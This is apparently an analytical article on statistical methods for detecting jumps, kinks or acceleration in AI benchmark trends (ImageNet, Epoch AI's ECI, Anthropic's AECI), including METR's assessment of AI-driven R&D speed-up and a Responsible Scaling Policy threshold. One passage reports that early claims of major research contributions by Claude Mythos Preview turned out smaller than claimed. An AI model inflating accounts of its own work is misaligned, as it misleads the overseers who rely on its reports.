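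Two free packages cover most current needs. The first, mcp, extends the approach of Carlin and colleagues, according to CRAN's *Regression with Multiple Change Points* (2024). RDocumentation's *mcp* describes it as intended for analysts who know the number of breaks and the form of each segment in advance. It can therefore fit the jump, kink and combined models separately. Users can replace its default priors (Lindeløv, *mcp*), and they should do so when comparing shapes because the limits discussed above matter so much.

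The package calculates some Bayes factors with the Savage-Dickey ratio. If a shape reduces to the line when one coefficient is zero, the Bayes factor for the line is that coefficient's posterior density at zero divided by its prior density at zero. For the ImageNet kink at 2011 with limits of ±1, the posterior density at zero is 0.54 and the prior density is 0.50. The data therefore make a slope change of exactly zero slightly more plausible, and the Bayes factor for the line is 1.08, as in the table.

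The other package, *Rbeast*, averages over many possible combinations of trend, seasonal cycle and abrupt change instead of choosing a single best model, and estimates how probable each change is. Its method comes from a 2019 paper by Zhao and colleagues on satellite images, where each location can have hundreds of measurements. You don't need to know the number of breaks in advance, but a short benchmark record gives the method little data.

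### A date posterior for AI progress

No published analysis appears to give a change-point posterior for an AI benchmark record. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), for example, instead tests for a change of pace at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. It finds a pronounced difference only for 2017 and describes its approach as statistically under-powered. A Bayesian version would have turned five separate comparisons into one set of probabilities.

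*TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI models' and human experts' judgement about research experiments, scans the models' release dates for a break in the trend. At each date with at least three models on either side, it fits separate lines before and after, and measures how much better they fit than a single line. For one of its two measures, the trend changed in December 2025. For the other, the improvement in fit is largest at the same date, but the p-value is 0.12. Records without a break would show an improvement at least this large at some date about 12 percent of the time. This doesn't imply an 88 percent chance of a break, because calculating that chance would require a prior.

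The 17 ECI records are enough to calculate a rough version of the missing posterior. The calculation is the same as for ImageNet, except that the exponent on the RSS is −7 because there are more results. The candidate dates run from January 2022 to August 2025, roughly the range that Epoch AI searched, and all have equal prior probability.

| | Prior flat on the slope change | Prior flat on the bend in the curve |
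|---|---|---|
| Middle of the posterior (median) | April 2024 | April 2024 |
| Probability that the kink was in 2024 | 60% | 71% |
| Probability that it came before o1-preview (12 September 2024) | 81% | 86% |
| Central 90 percent of the probability | March 2022 to April 2025 | April 2023 to January 2025 |

Both priors give the same most likely date as Epoch AI, but with more uncertainty than the 17-month bootstrap interval. The first prior gives a long tail of early dates for the same reason as in the ImageNet example, and part of that tail describes a slowdown in early 2022. The third row bears on whether reasoning models explain the speed-up. If there was a single kink, it probably came before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, though the 14 to 19 percent probability of a later date is too high to ignore. A sudden gain with the first reasoning models could also make the estimated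 date earlier, because a kink model can fit a jump only by moving the kink earlier.

This posterior's main weakness is that it treats each ECI score as exact. The Bayesian version of the index, which Epoch AI announced in November 2026 (*Our latest work*), provides what is needed to correct this. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, this version makes no assumption about how capability changes with release date, so it has no built-in trend or break to bias the result.

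The fitting procedure produces thousands of complete sets of scores that are consistent with the benchmark data. An analyst could calculate the posterior for the change-point date from each set and average the results. Using complete sets matters because errors in the scores are related. For example, if a benchmark is harder than estimated, the scores of all the models tested on it are affected. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have the same scores in every set because they define the scale.

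### Forecasting from all the shapes at once

Forecasting from only the most probable shape ignores the others, even if their combined probability is more than half. Model averaging makes a forecast from each shape and weights it by that shape's posterior probability. Forecasts for different break dates within a shape are averaged the same way. Barry and Hartigan (1992), in *Product Partition Models for Change Point Problems*, average forecasts in this way over every possible division of the series into blocks.

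Averaging matters more when the forecasts differ more. The five shapes, fitted to all eight ImageNet results on the log scale, predict an error between 1.27 and 1.37 percent for a 2018 contest, which never took place. These forecasts are close because all the shapes follow the same recent results, so the choice of weights hardly affects the average. That forecast therefore doesn't require knowing whether progress jumped or kinked around 2012.

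At the end of 2012, by contrast, the jump, kink and quadratic gave error forecasts for 2015 of 12.6, 4.2 and 0.5 percent. With equal weights, their average is 5.8 percent, or 3.0 percent on the log scale. The actual error of 3.57 percent fell between these two averages by luck. No shape predicted either average, and a single number doesn't show how far apart the forecasts were. A more useful forecast gives all three values with their probabilities, so that readers can see which results in the next contest would change the weights.

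## Does predicting later results separate the shapes better?

With information criteria and Bayes factors, the analyst scores each shape on the same results used to fit it, and a penalty or a prior offsets the advantage this gives flexible curves. In hold-out prediction, the analyst fits each shape to the early part of the record, forecasts the rest and measures the errors. This removes the advantage, since a close fit to the early results doesn't count towards a curve's score, and nobody has to decide how much to penalize an extra parameter.

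The misses below are root-mean-square errors, the square root of the average squared miss. An error of 0.25 on the log scale means the forecasts are typically off by a factor of about 1.28.

### One split or many

The simplest test splits the record once, at a date the analyst picks. Svetunkov (2025), in *Rolling Origin*, warns that an outlier or a level shift can make a poor forecasting method beat a better one in such a test. That is a serious problem here because a level shift is one of the shapes being compared.

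An expanding window repeats the test. The analyst fits the shapes to the first few results, forecasts the later ones and records the errors, then adds the next result to the training data and repeats. After the last result, the analyst averages the errors. *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of combined forecasts, uses this method and notes that most practitioners prefer it for short series because every fit uses the whole history so far. A sliding window instead drops the oldest result each time a new one arrives. It suits series whose distant past no longer matters, but on a short benchmark record it would soon discard everything from before the suspected break.

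Repeating the test doesn't add data, though. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, warns that tests of this kind still use the available data inefficiently and may not be applicable when there are few results.

### Why shuffled cross-validation misleads

Machine learning researchers more often use cross-validation. They shuffle the data, divide them into equal groups, and predict each group from a fit to all the others, so every result is used for both training and testing. This method assumes that the observations are independent and come from the same distribution. Benchmark histories break both assumptions, because scores build on each other and keep improving.

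Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, tested how accurately each method estimates a forecaster's actual error. On artificial series whose average and variability stay constant, cross-validation worked acceptably. On 62 real series, many of which drift or change character, tests that always predict later data from earlier data gave the best estimates. The study's forecasts used each series' own recent values, not curves fitted to dates, but the reason for caution about cross-validation is stronger for curves.

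Shuffled cross-validation mostly fills gaps between known results, which forecasting never does. In the ImageNet record, if we leave out each contest from 2011 to 2016 in turn and predict it from a fit to the log errors of the other seven, the straight line typically misses by 0.16 and the quadratic by 0.18, so the two look about equally good. But if we leave out 2017, which has no later contest to constrain the curve, the line misses by 0.16 and the quadratic by 0.42.

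### ImageNet as seen from 2014

Suppose an analyst had fitted the five shapes to the log errors from 2010 to 2014 and forecast the last three contests.

| Shape, fitted to 2010–2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | Root-mean-square log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 5.2 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Jump in 2012 | 5.1 | 3.5 | **2.4** | 0.23 |
| Kink at the 2011 contest | 4.5 | **2.9** | 1.9 | **0.17** |
| Jump and kink | 4.4 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 0.18 |
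| Quadratic | **3.5** | 1.6 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Actual winner | 3.57 | 2.99 | 2.25 | – |

A different shape gives the closest prediction in each year. The quadratic is almost exact one year ahead but wrong by a factor of 3.5 three years ahead, because its slope keeps steepening until the predicted error falls by 59 percent a year. Nothing in the 2014 data reveals this problem, and the quadratic's RSS on the five training results is only a fifth of the line's.

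Its success in 2015 was also partly luck. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) reached 3.57 percent error with a new design that made very deep networks, up to 152 layers, easier to train. A curve fitted to error rates contains no information about when such an idea will arrive.

The jump model comes closest to the 2017 result, but this isn't good evidence for a jump. Its fitted shift in 2012 is a 3 percent rise in error, so the fitted curve is nearly a straight line with a small step in the wrong direction.

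The kink has the smallest error overall, but its lead over the jump-and-kink model is negligible and depends on the break date. Placing the break midway between the 2011 and 2012 contests changes the kink's forecasts to 4.3, 2.6 and 1.6 percent and raises its error from 0.17 to 0.22, only slightly below the jump's.

### ImageNet with an expanding window

The 2014 split was arbitrary, so the next table repeats the exercise from every possible starting point. The earliest is 2013, because the jump and kink model needs two results after the break. Each row gives the root-mean-square log error over all the contests that followed.

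| Training data | Line | Jump | Kink at 2011 | Jump and kink | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2013 | 0.47 | 0.74 | **0.22** | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| 2010–2014 | 0.25 | 0.23 | **0.17** | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| 2010–2015 | **0.15** | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 2010–2016 | **0.16** | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.26 | 0.37 | **0.25** | 0.31 | 0.73 |

The kink predicts best in the first two rows and the line in the last two, so they are nearly tied overall. The error fell by 47 percent in 2015, which steepened every fitted curve just before progress slowed. All the forecasts in the last two rows are therefore too optimistic, but the line's are the least so because it was the least steep. The slowdown was not limited to one team, since ImageNet lists three teams with errors between 2.99 and 3.04 percent in 2016.

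Scoring only the next contest slightly widens the kink's lead. Its error is 0.22, compared with 0.25 for both the line and the jump-and-kink model. The quadratic remains last at 0.36, although it made by far the best forecasts for 2014 and 2015.

The test clearly rejects the quadratic, which the log-scale RSS could not do. It is no more decisive than the information criteria in choosing between a constant pace and a kink. It is also biased towards the kink, because an analyst in 2013 would not have known that 2011 would turn out to be the best place for the break.

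### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

The largest test of this kind on AI progress is Epoch AI's report of April 2026, which covers four measures. The first two are the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022, and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The third is an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks, including MATH Level 5, FrontierMath and mock versions of the AIME, an American school competition. The fourth comes from WeirdML, a benchmark in which AI models write code for unusual machine learning problems.

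Epoch AI prepared the data for each measure in four ways. Three are the record series and the two daily versions described earlier. The fourth uses the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record.

Five of the eight curves are the smooth accelerating ones introduced earlier. The others are a single straight line, a pair of lines with one for reasoning models and one for all others, and a line with at most one kink, which is included only if it improves the BIC score.

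The first training window has to contain at least four or five results for each curve, so its end date differs between measures.

| Measure | First training window ends | Full six-month periods from then to the report | Best curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | June 2024 | 3 | Separate lines |
| METR time horizon (log) | January 2024 | 4 | Separate lines |
| Mathematics index | September 2024 | 3 | Separate lines |
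| WeirdML index | January 2025 | 2 | Single line |

From there the window grows by one observation at a time. At each step Epoch AI calculated the error for the next result alone and for all results within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It chose six months as the main horizon in advance. The ImageNet example shows that a choice made afterwards could easily have determined which shape predicted best. For the two kinds of data based on releases, Epoch AI calculated the errors both per release and per day, so that a burst of launches would not dominate.

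The separate lines did best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started with a one-off gain and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch AI reports that its broad conclusions hold for all four ways of preparing the data. But several other accelerating curves also did well on each measure, so Epoch AI does not claim to know the exact growth rate.

To decide which curves were close to the best, Epoch AI removed one observation at a time and ranked the curves again. For the daily series, it removed a continuous block of 10 percent instead. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5 percent of these trials joined the "best-performing" set. In a record of 20 or fewer releases, a curve therefore qualifies if removing any single release puts it ahead of the winner. This is a useful check, but Epoch AI rightly calls the technique approximate and not a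 formal statistical test. Removing a release shows how much the ranking depends on it, but can't show how the curves would have ranked if the next two years had gone differently.

### Overlapping windows and unlearnable breaks

An expanding window produces many error figures from little evidence. In the ImageNet table, each shape has ten misses, but they come from only four contests, and the 2017 result counts four times. Epoch AI's six-month windows overlap in the same way. A model released in spring 2025 enters the score of every window that closed during the previous six months, so one surprising release raises or lowers all of those errors together. The third column of the table above is a better guide to the amount of evidence, with at most four separate six-month periods for any measure. The measures also cover many of the same AI models, so they are not independent.

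A more basic limit is that a break can't be estimated from data that precede it. A kink model fitted to the two ImageNet contests before 2012 is a straight line, so it makes the same forecast error as the straight-line model. An expanding-window test counts such errors against the kink model even if the kink is real, and the model's forecasts can improve only in the windows after the change. A curve that bends upwards from the start is right about the direction of change in both periods. With so few windows, the ranking depends partly on how many fall on each side of the break.

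The separate lines are particularly hard to test this way. In the ECI table from September 2026, the first reasoning model to set a record is o1-mini, from September 2024, and the second is o1, from December. A window that ends in June 2024 contains no reasoning models, so it can't determine a line for them. The records can't determine that line's slope until the end of 2024, and then only from two results, so the test of the faster trend only really begins in 2025.

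Scores also change after they are published. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, estimates all the scores together, so new results can change those of old models. Epoch AI's table with scores up to December 2025 puts Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0 and GPT-5.2 at 152.0. The September 2026 table reverses their order, with Gemini 3 Pro at 153.1 and GPT-5.2 at 153.3. A test that uses today's scores for a window ending in June 2024 therefore fits the curves to slightly cleaner data than any forecaster had at the time.

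Finally, a series that contains only records leaves out the periods between them. According to the September table, no AI model released between 9 June and mid-August 2026 beat Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5, while the fitted trend rose to 164.5. A test that uses only record-setting releases doesn't count this shortfall as error until a model sets a new record. The daily series, which carries the best score forward, does count it, which is a good reason to include that series.

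### A label chosen after the event

The other seven curves use only dates and scores, while the separate lines also use whether each AI model is a reasoning model. Epoch AI chose that distinction after reasoning models had become important. An analyst in early 2024 could have sorted models by many other properties, such as size, developer or the ability to process images. Most of those splits would not have helped with forecasting, and nobody would now include them in the comparison.

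The label still has some value for forecasting, because anyone can apply it once a developer has announced a reasoning model, before seeing the scores. From 2025 onwards, the separate lines therefore gave fair forecasts for models whose type was known. The test can't measure how likely an analyst was to pick the right label beforehand.

The reasoning label depends partly on release date. For its September 2026 follow-up, Epoch AI counted every model up to GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as non-reasoning, except for a list of seven. It counted every later model as reasoning. After February 2025, the label therefore adds no information to the curve fit beyond what a break date would provide.

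In that follow-up, the reasoning record rises by 14 points a year and the non-reasoning record by 6. On the day o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the other, or about nine months of progress at the slower pace. By the end of February 2025 the gap was 8.3 points. Those figures look like a clear jump and kink, but the slower line fits its own data poorly. These are the non-reasoning records at three dates:

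| AI model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 |

The non-reasoning record hardly moved for almost a year and then gained 11 points in the next year. A straight line through the nine records from Claude 3 Opus onwards rises by 10.8 points a year, so the reasoning trend is only about 1.3 times as steep. Starting the line at the end of a lull exaggerates the later pace, and GPT-4's score is uncertain (the interval is 120.8 to 130.1). But non-reasoning models seem to have sped up as well, starting in the spring of 2024, before the first reasoning model appeared.

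A shared cause is still possible. Epoch AI says its two categories are not cleanly divided, because several things changed within a few months. Developers used more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) after the initial training, let their models do more computation per answer, and trained them to write out intermediate steps. The additional reinforcement learning could have improved conventional models too. The separate lines' success in the forecasting test is therefore stronger evidence for a faster pace since 2024 than for any one of these explanations.

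Epoch AI cautions that the three measures that sped up lean heavily on programming and mathematics, which developers have deliberately targeted and where a computer can check the answers. Tasks without these features may not have sped up. The fourth measure, WeirdML, did not show a speedup. Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML's rules may explain this, since models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on that setting. However, WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real change of pace.

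### Forecasting the records of 2026

Results published after an analysis provide the fairest test, because nobody could have adjusted the curves to them. Epoch AI's earlier two-segment fit used 17 ECI records up to November 2025. The September table lists scores for five more records, set between December 2025 and June 2026. The forecasts below come from refitting each shape to the original 17 records or, for the last shape, to the eight reasoning models among them.

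| Shape, fitted to records up to November 2025 | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Root-mean-square error over five records (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 155.5 | 156.9 | 4.7 |
| Kink in April 2024 | 160.9 | 162.9 | 0.78 |
| Quadratic | 161.1 | 163.4 | **0.75** |
| Separate line for reasoning models | 159.4 | 161.1 | 1.3 |
| Actual | 161.7 | 162.5 | – |

The single line's predictions were too low for all five records, by 3 to 6 points, so the later results confirm that the ECI has been rising faster than its average pace since 2021. This is much stronger evidence against the line than the AICc comparison on the original records, which favoured the kink over the line by as little as 2 to 1.

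The prediction errors don't favor either the kink or the quadratic. They differ by only 0.03 points, while re-estimating the index moved Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 by about a point each. For the same reason, the separate line's slightly larger error doesn't count against it. Seven months of new records were enough to reject a constant pace, but they provide almost no evidence about whether the pace changed suddenly or gradually.

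Epoch AI has since published dated forecasts that later records can test. Its trend for reasoning models, based on data from 1 September 2026, reaches 169.9 on 1 January 2027, with a 90 percent interval from 166.2 to 176.4 for a new record. Extended to the same date, the April 2024 kink gives 171.6 and the quadratic 173.8. Both are well inside the interval, so a record in that range would be compatible with all three shapes. The single line gives 163.0, which is below the interval and only half a point above the record set in June.

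## Is a surprising new result a jump or a faster trend?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview and offered it only to selected partners because it was so good at breaking into computer systems. It also scored well above Anthropic's earlier trend. Forecasters that week had one surprising result and no later ones, much like an ImageNet analyst at the end of 2012. Seven months of later results now show which forecasts held up.

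Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the tests of Mythos Preview, tracks the trend with the Anthropic ECI (AECI), the company's version of Epoch AI's index. The AECI covers about 300 AI models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few models and benchmarks link the internal scores to the public ones, so AECI and ECI values are not comparable. To measure how much the trend changed, Anthropic takes each Claude model's best-scoring configuration, drops any model that did not set a company record, and fits one line before a break and another after it. It then divides the later slope by the earlier one. Anthropic tried the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

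| Break at | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Ratio | Months from break to Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 | 4.4 |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 | 2.0 |

### Why moving the break by one model matters so much

The earlier slope hardly changes between the two rows. The later slope more than doubles because the line has less time in which to climb to the same surprising score. If the newest model lies $E$ points above the old line, and the two lines meet $\Delta$ years before it, then

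$$\text{ratio} = 1 + \frac{E}{b\,\Delta}$$

where $b$ is the old slope. With its next model, Anthropic published a surplus of 5.8 points for Mythos Preview over an old slope of 13.6 points a year. The formula then gives a ratio of 2.2 for a break at Opus 4.5 and 3.6 for a break at Opus 4.6. A break one week before the announcement would give about 23. The size of the surprise is the same in all three cases.

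A late break also makes the slope after it more sensitive to errors in the newest score. If Mythos Preview's true AECI were two points lower, that slope would fall by about 5 points a year with the break at Opus 4.5 and by 12 with the break at Opus 4.6. An error of that size is quite possible, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview and few could measure how far ahead it was. Anthropic calls its error bars quite large, but they may still be too narrow. Anthropic obtained them by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80 percent of the benchmarks. For a simple average, the spread of results from such refits is only about half the true sampling error.

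Anthropic introduced the slope ratio with the model that departed from the trend, which raises the same worry as dating a break after seeing the data. The company tried to address this by refitting the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break while it is the newest. The check is sensible because the last point in a record always has the most influence on the last slope. Anthropic also said it did not know whether the faster trend would continue.

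### Opus 4.7 lands on the old line

Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7. In the system card, Anthropic fitted a line to the eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 and found the new model 1.0 point above it, within the historical scatter. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the same line. At 13.6 points a year, those leads equal about four weeks and five months of progress, respectively.

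Opus 4.7 scored about 4.5 points less than a model Anthropic already had, so it shows only that the frontier was at least as high as Opus 4.7's score, which was already known. Anthropic left it out of the slope ratio for this reason. A kink at Opus 4.5 implies a frontier about 5 points above the old line by mid-April. Opus 4.7 was far below that, but its score is not evidence that progress returned to the old pace.

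The Opus 4.7 result is more informative about the cause of the surprise. Faster research across the company should have improved the Opus models as well as Mythos Preview, while a gain specific to a new class of model would have left Opus on its old trend line. The result is therefore evidence for a one-off gain, but only weak evidence, because a research advance may reach the strongest model first and the others some months later.

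### What each shape predicted for October

The next table gives the predicted lead over the old line, in AECI points. The kinks use the slopes above and start on the release dates of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

| Shape | Early April 2026 | Early July 2026 | Early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump with Mythos Preview | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Kink at Opus 4.5 | 4.9 | 8.2 | 11.5 |
| Kink at Opus 4.6 | 8.6 | 21.5 | 34.3 |

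In April the jump and the earlier kink differed by less than a point, so no analysis of the scores available then could have chosen between them. The gap reaches 5.7 points by October because the kink adds 13.3 points a year to the old pace, while the jump leaves that pace unchanged.

The kink at Opus 4.6 already had a problem in April, because it implies that Mythos Preview stood 8.6 points above the old line rather than 5.8. The two values come from separate fits with different old slopes, and Anthropic may also have re-estimated the scores in between. Either way, the surprise in the steeper fit had shrunk by about a third by the next system card.

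### METR's assessment

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to the same article. METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

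METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The estimate includes unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, that finished training between July and October. METR's overall comparison has a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025, so the slower progress before the 2024 break in trend that Epoch AI identified does not inflate the ratio.

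If the frontier advances for a year at 1.9 times its old pace of 15.5 points a year, it ends about 14 points above the old trend line. The model with a kink at Opus 4.5 comes closest, at 11.5 points, and most of the difference is because METR starts the faster pace about two months earlier. The model with a kink at Opus 4.6 overshot by 20 points. The lowest of the ratios Anthropic published in April turned out to be the best forecast.

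METR also described the change as two years of progress in one. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes it as saying that Anthropic had made as much benchmark progress in the past year "as they did between October 2023 and October 2025". This comparison alone can't distinguish a jump from a faster trend, since a single jump worth a year of progress would produce the same total. It only rules out a jump as small as 5.8 points.

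### Did the later models rule out a jump?

METR's interval, which starts at 1.5 times the old slope, does not firmly exclude a pure jump. Suppose the only change in the year from October 2025 was a 5.8-point jump in early April, with results spread evenly through the year. A line fitted to that year would still be about 1.4 times as steep as the old one if the two lines had to meet, and nearly 1.6 times as steep if they did not.

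The models that came after April are a better test, because under a pure jump they should follow a line parallel to the old one. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the public record can validly be read this way, with one step up at Mythos Preview and an unchanged pace otherwise, but that the internal models ruled it out. With those models included, the estimated ratio rose to about 1.9, from about 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5.

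A jump followed by a faster trend fits too. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) posted several redrawn versions of METR's chart. With a jump at Mythos Preview, the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. Delaying the change of slope by ten weeks, to give researchers time to make use of a better model, raised the ratio to 1.69. These are informal fits on an internet forum, made with the help of an AI model. A 5.8-point jump followed by 1.63 times the old pace puts the frontier 10.6 points above the old line in early October, against 11.5 for a kink without a jump. The scores' error bars are too large to resolve that 0.9-point difference. By April 2027 the two forecasts will be about 2.6 points apart.

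The later data are evidence against a jump alone, but they don't show how much of the year's gain came from a jump. That share affects the forecast because a jump does not recur. If the underlying trend is 1.63 times the old pace, Anthropic's scores should rise by about 25 points in the coming year, compared with 29 under METR's estimate.

dprkay points out that two of the internal models, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3, have the same dates as public models and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points. If these pairs are versions of the same underlying model, much of the new information about the slope comes from just two models, the final Model 3 and Model 4.

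The size of a jump also depends on the date used for the model. Developers have a model for weeks or months before they announce it. Anthropic's staff were using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, and plotting the announced score at that date would raise its lead over the old line from 5.8 to 7.4 points. A chart that includes internal models is therefore fair only if it treats old and new models alike. The only older unreleased model that The Indian Express mentions dates from 2022. If stronger internal models from 2024 and 2025 are missing, part of the apparent speed-up comes from a change in which models are included.

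METR listed several caveats. Bot Mutiny reports that the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and was 1.4 with models from all developers. METR says this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. A third possibility is that Anthropic was catching up, since a company that starts behind the field can speed up while the field does not. The public ECI gives this some support, because the trend fitted to records up to November 2025 predicted the June 2026 record to within half a point, with no sign of a second speed-up.

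The faster pace may also be limited to the kind of task that benchmarks contain. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR restricted its conclusion to well-specified tasks, which a computer program or a language model can grade, and said that progress on messier work might not have accelerated. Given all these caveats, METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

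### Thresholds defined by a doubled pace

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the precautions required for different AI capabilities, includes a threshold for automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automating research dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling its pace so that two years of progress happen in one. Anthropic is concerned about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and it intends the threshold to be reached early in that loop.

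A jump can cross a doubling threshold without any such loop if the analyst measures over a short enough period. With an old pace of 13.6 points a year, a 5.8-point jump makes progress look 1.4 times as fast over twelve months and 1.85 times as fast over six. Over any period shorter than about five months that includes the jump, the measured pace more than doubles. Once the period no longer includes the jump, the ratio returns to 1. A policy that specifies a rate therefore also needs to specify the period over which to measure it.

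With a kink, the ratio stays constant, so at 1.86 or 1.9 progress would remain just under the threshold indefinitely, and whether an analysis reported a crossing would depend on measurement error. With smooth acceleration, the average understates the current pace. If Anthropic's pace rose steadily from the old rate in October 2025 and averaged 1.9 times that rate over the next year, it would have reached 2.8 times the old rate by October 2026, well past the threshold. dprkay suspects something in between, with a ratio of about 1.5 for much of 2026 and about 2 more recently.

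The threshold also applies only to acceleration caused by AI. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. AI alone would have doubled the pace if the total ratio were 2.25, which is well inside METR's interval.

In April Anthropic had argued that AI caused little of the bend at Mythos Preview. Staff who worked on the model attributed the identifiable gains to human research, and when the company checked several early claims of major contributions by the model, it found the contributions were smaller than claimed. Employees reported being about four times as productive with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic judged that this would less than double overall progress, because researchers also need computing power to test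 their ideas, and that a doubling would take an uplift roughly ten times as large, or about 40-fold. By the autumn, users of the most capable internal model were reporting an uplift of about 12-fold in informal polls and interviews. If progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, and a 40-fold uplift doubles it, then a 12-fold uplift multiplies it by 1.6. That is close to the 1.7 implied by METR's guess, but self-reported productivity is too unreliable for the agreement to be strong evidence.

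Anthropic's policy also uses the overall trend to rule out acceleration caused by AI. If progress is not accelerating, the company can be reasonably sure that AI is not causing any acceleration. This reasoning fails if AI's help is offsetting diminishing returns or slower growth in computing power, since the trend could then stay straight. A record too short to reveal a moderate kink can't rule one out either.

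How close Anthropic was to the threshold remained in dispute. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher value plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

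Outsiders can do little to establish what caused the faster progress. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. One researcher's preferred explanation appears in the report only as a redacted non-AI factor. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing what drives the speed-up would hurt Anthropic commercially and help other developers go faster. He promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stands against its own policy.

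## Why do sparse records fail to separate the shapes?

In the records so far, it was much easier to reject a constant pace than to choose between a kink and a smooth curve. This has little to do with any particular benchmark, because a parabola can match most of a kink's shape, and only the small remaining difference helps to tell the two apart.

### How much of a kink a parabola can copy

Suppose a record has evenly spaced results and a kink exactly in the middle, and let time $x$ run from −1 at the first result to 1 at the last. Both shapes include a straight line, so any steady trend doesn't affect the comparison. Without that trend, the kink is a V, the curve $|x|$.

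The best straight line through the V is flat, at its average height of 1/2. The mean squared gap between the two is

$$\frac12\int_{-1}^{1}\left(|x|-\tfrac12\right)^2dx=\frac13-\frac14=\frac1{12}$$

The best quadratic is $\tfrac{3}{16}+\tfrac{15}{16}x^2$. Its curved term removes 5/64 of that mean square, which leaves

$$\frac1{12}-\frac5{64}=\frac1{192}$$

So the mean squared gap between the kink and the quadratic is one sixteenth of the gap between the kink and a line. If the results scatter around the true shape with standard deviation $\sigma$, then after $n$ results the true shape's log-likelihood exceeds the other shape's by an average of $n/(2\sigma^2)$ times the mean squared gap between them. Telling a kink from a quadratic therefore takes 16 times as many results as telling it from a line.

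The same calculation for a jump in the middle of the record gives a very different pattern.

| Best curve of this kind removed | Left of the kink $\lvert x\rvert$ | Left of a jump of height 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 1/12 | 1/16 |
| Quadratic | 1/192 | 1/16 |
| Cubic | 1/192 | 9/256 |
| Quartic | 1/768 | 9/256 |

A jump in the middle of a record is antisymmetric, so adding a quadratic term to a line doesn't improve the fit. A cubic still leaves 9/16 of the signal that distinguishes the jump from a line. A jump twice as large as the typical scatter needs about 24 results to beat a line by 20 to 1, and about 43 to beat a cubic. These curves bend gently, but a steep logistic can match a jump completely if no result falls on its slope, because a jump and a rapid rise between two observations look the same.

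### The calculation for the ECI

Epoch AI's fit to the 17 ECI records has a slope change of 7.1 points a year over almost four years. Half of the change lies on each side of the average pace, so after two years the V has a height of 7.1 points. The published AIC implies a scatter of about 2.85 points. Suppose also that the kink lies in the middle at a known date, and that the results are evenly spaced with independent errors of equal size. Then

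$$\text{likelihood ratio}\approx\exp\left(\frac{17\times7.1^2/192}{2\times2.85^2}\right)=e^{0.27}\approx1.3$$

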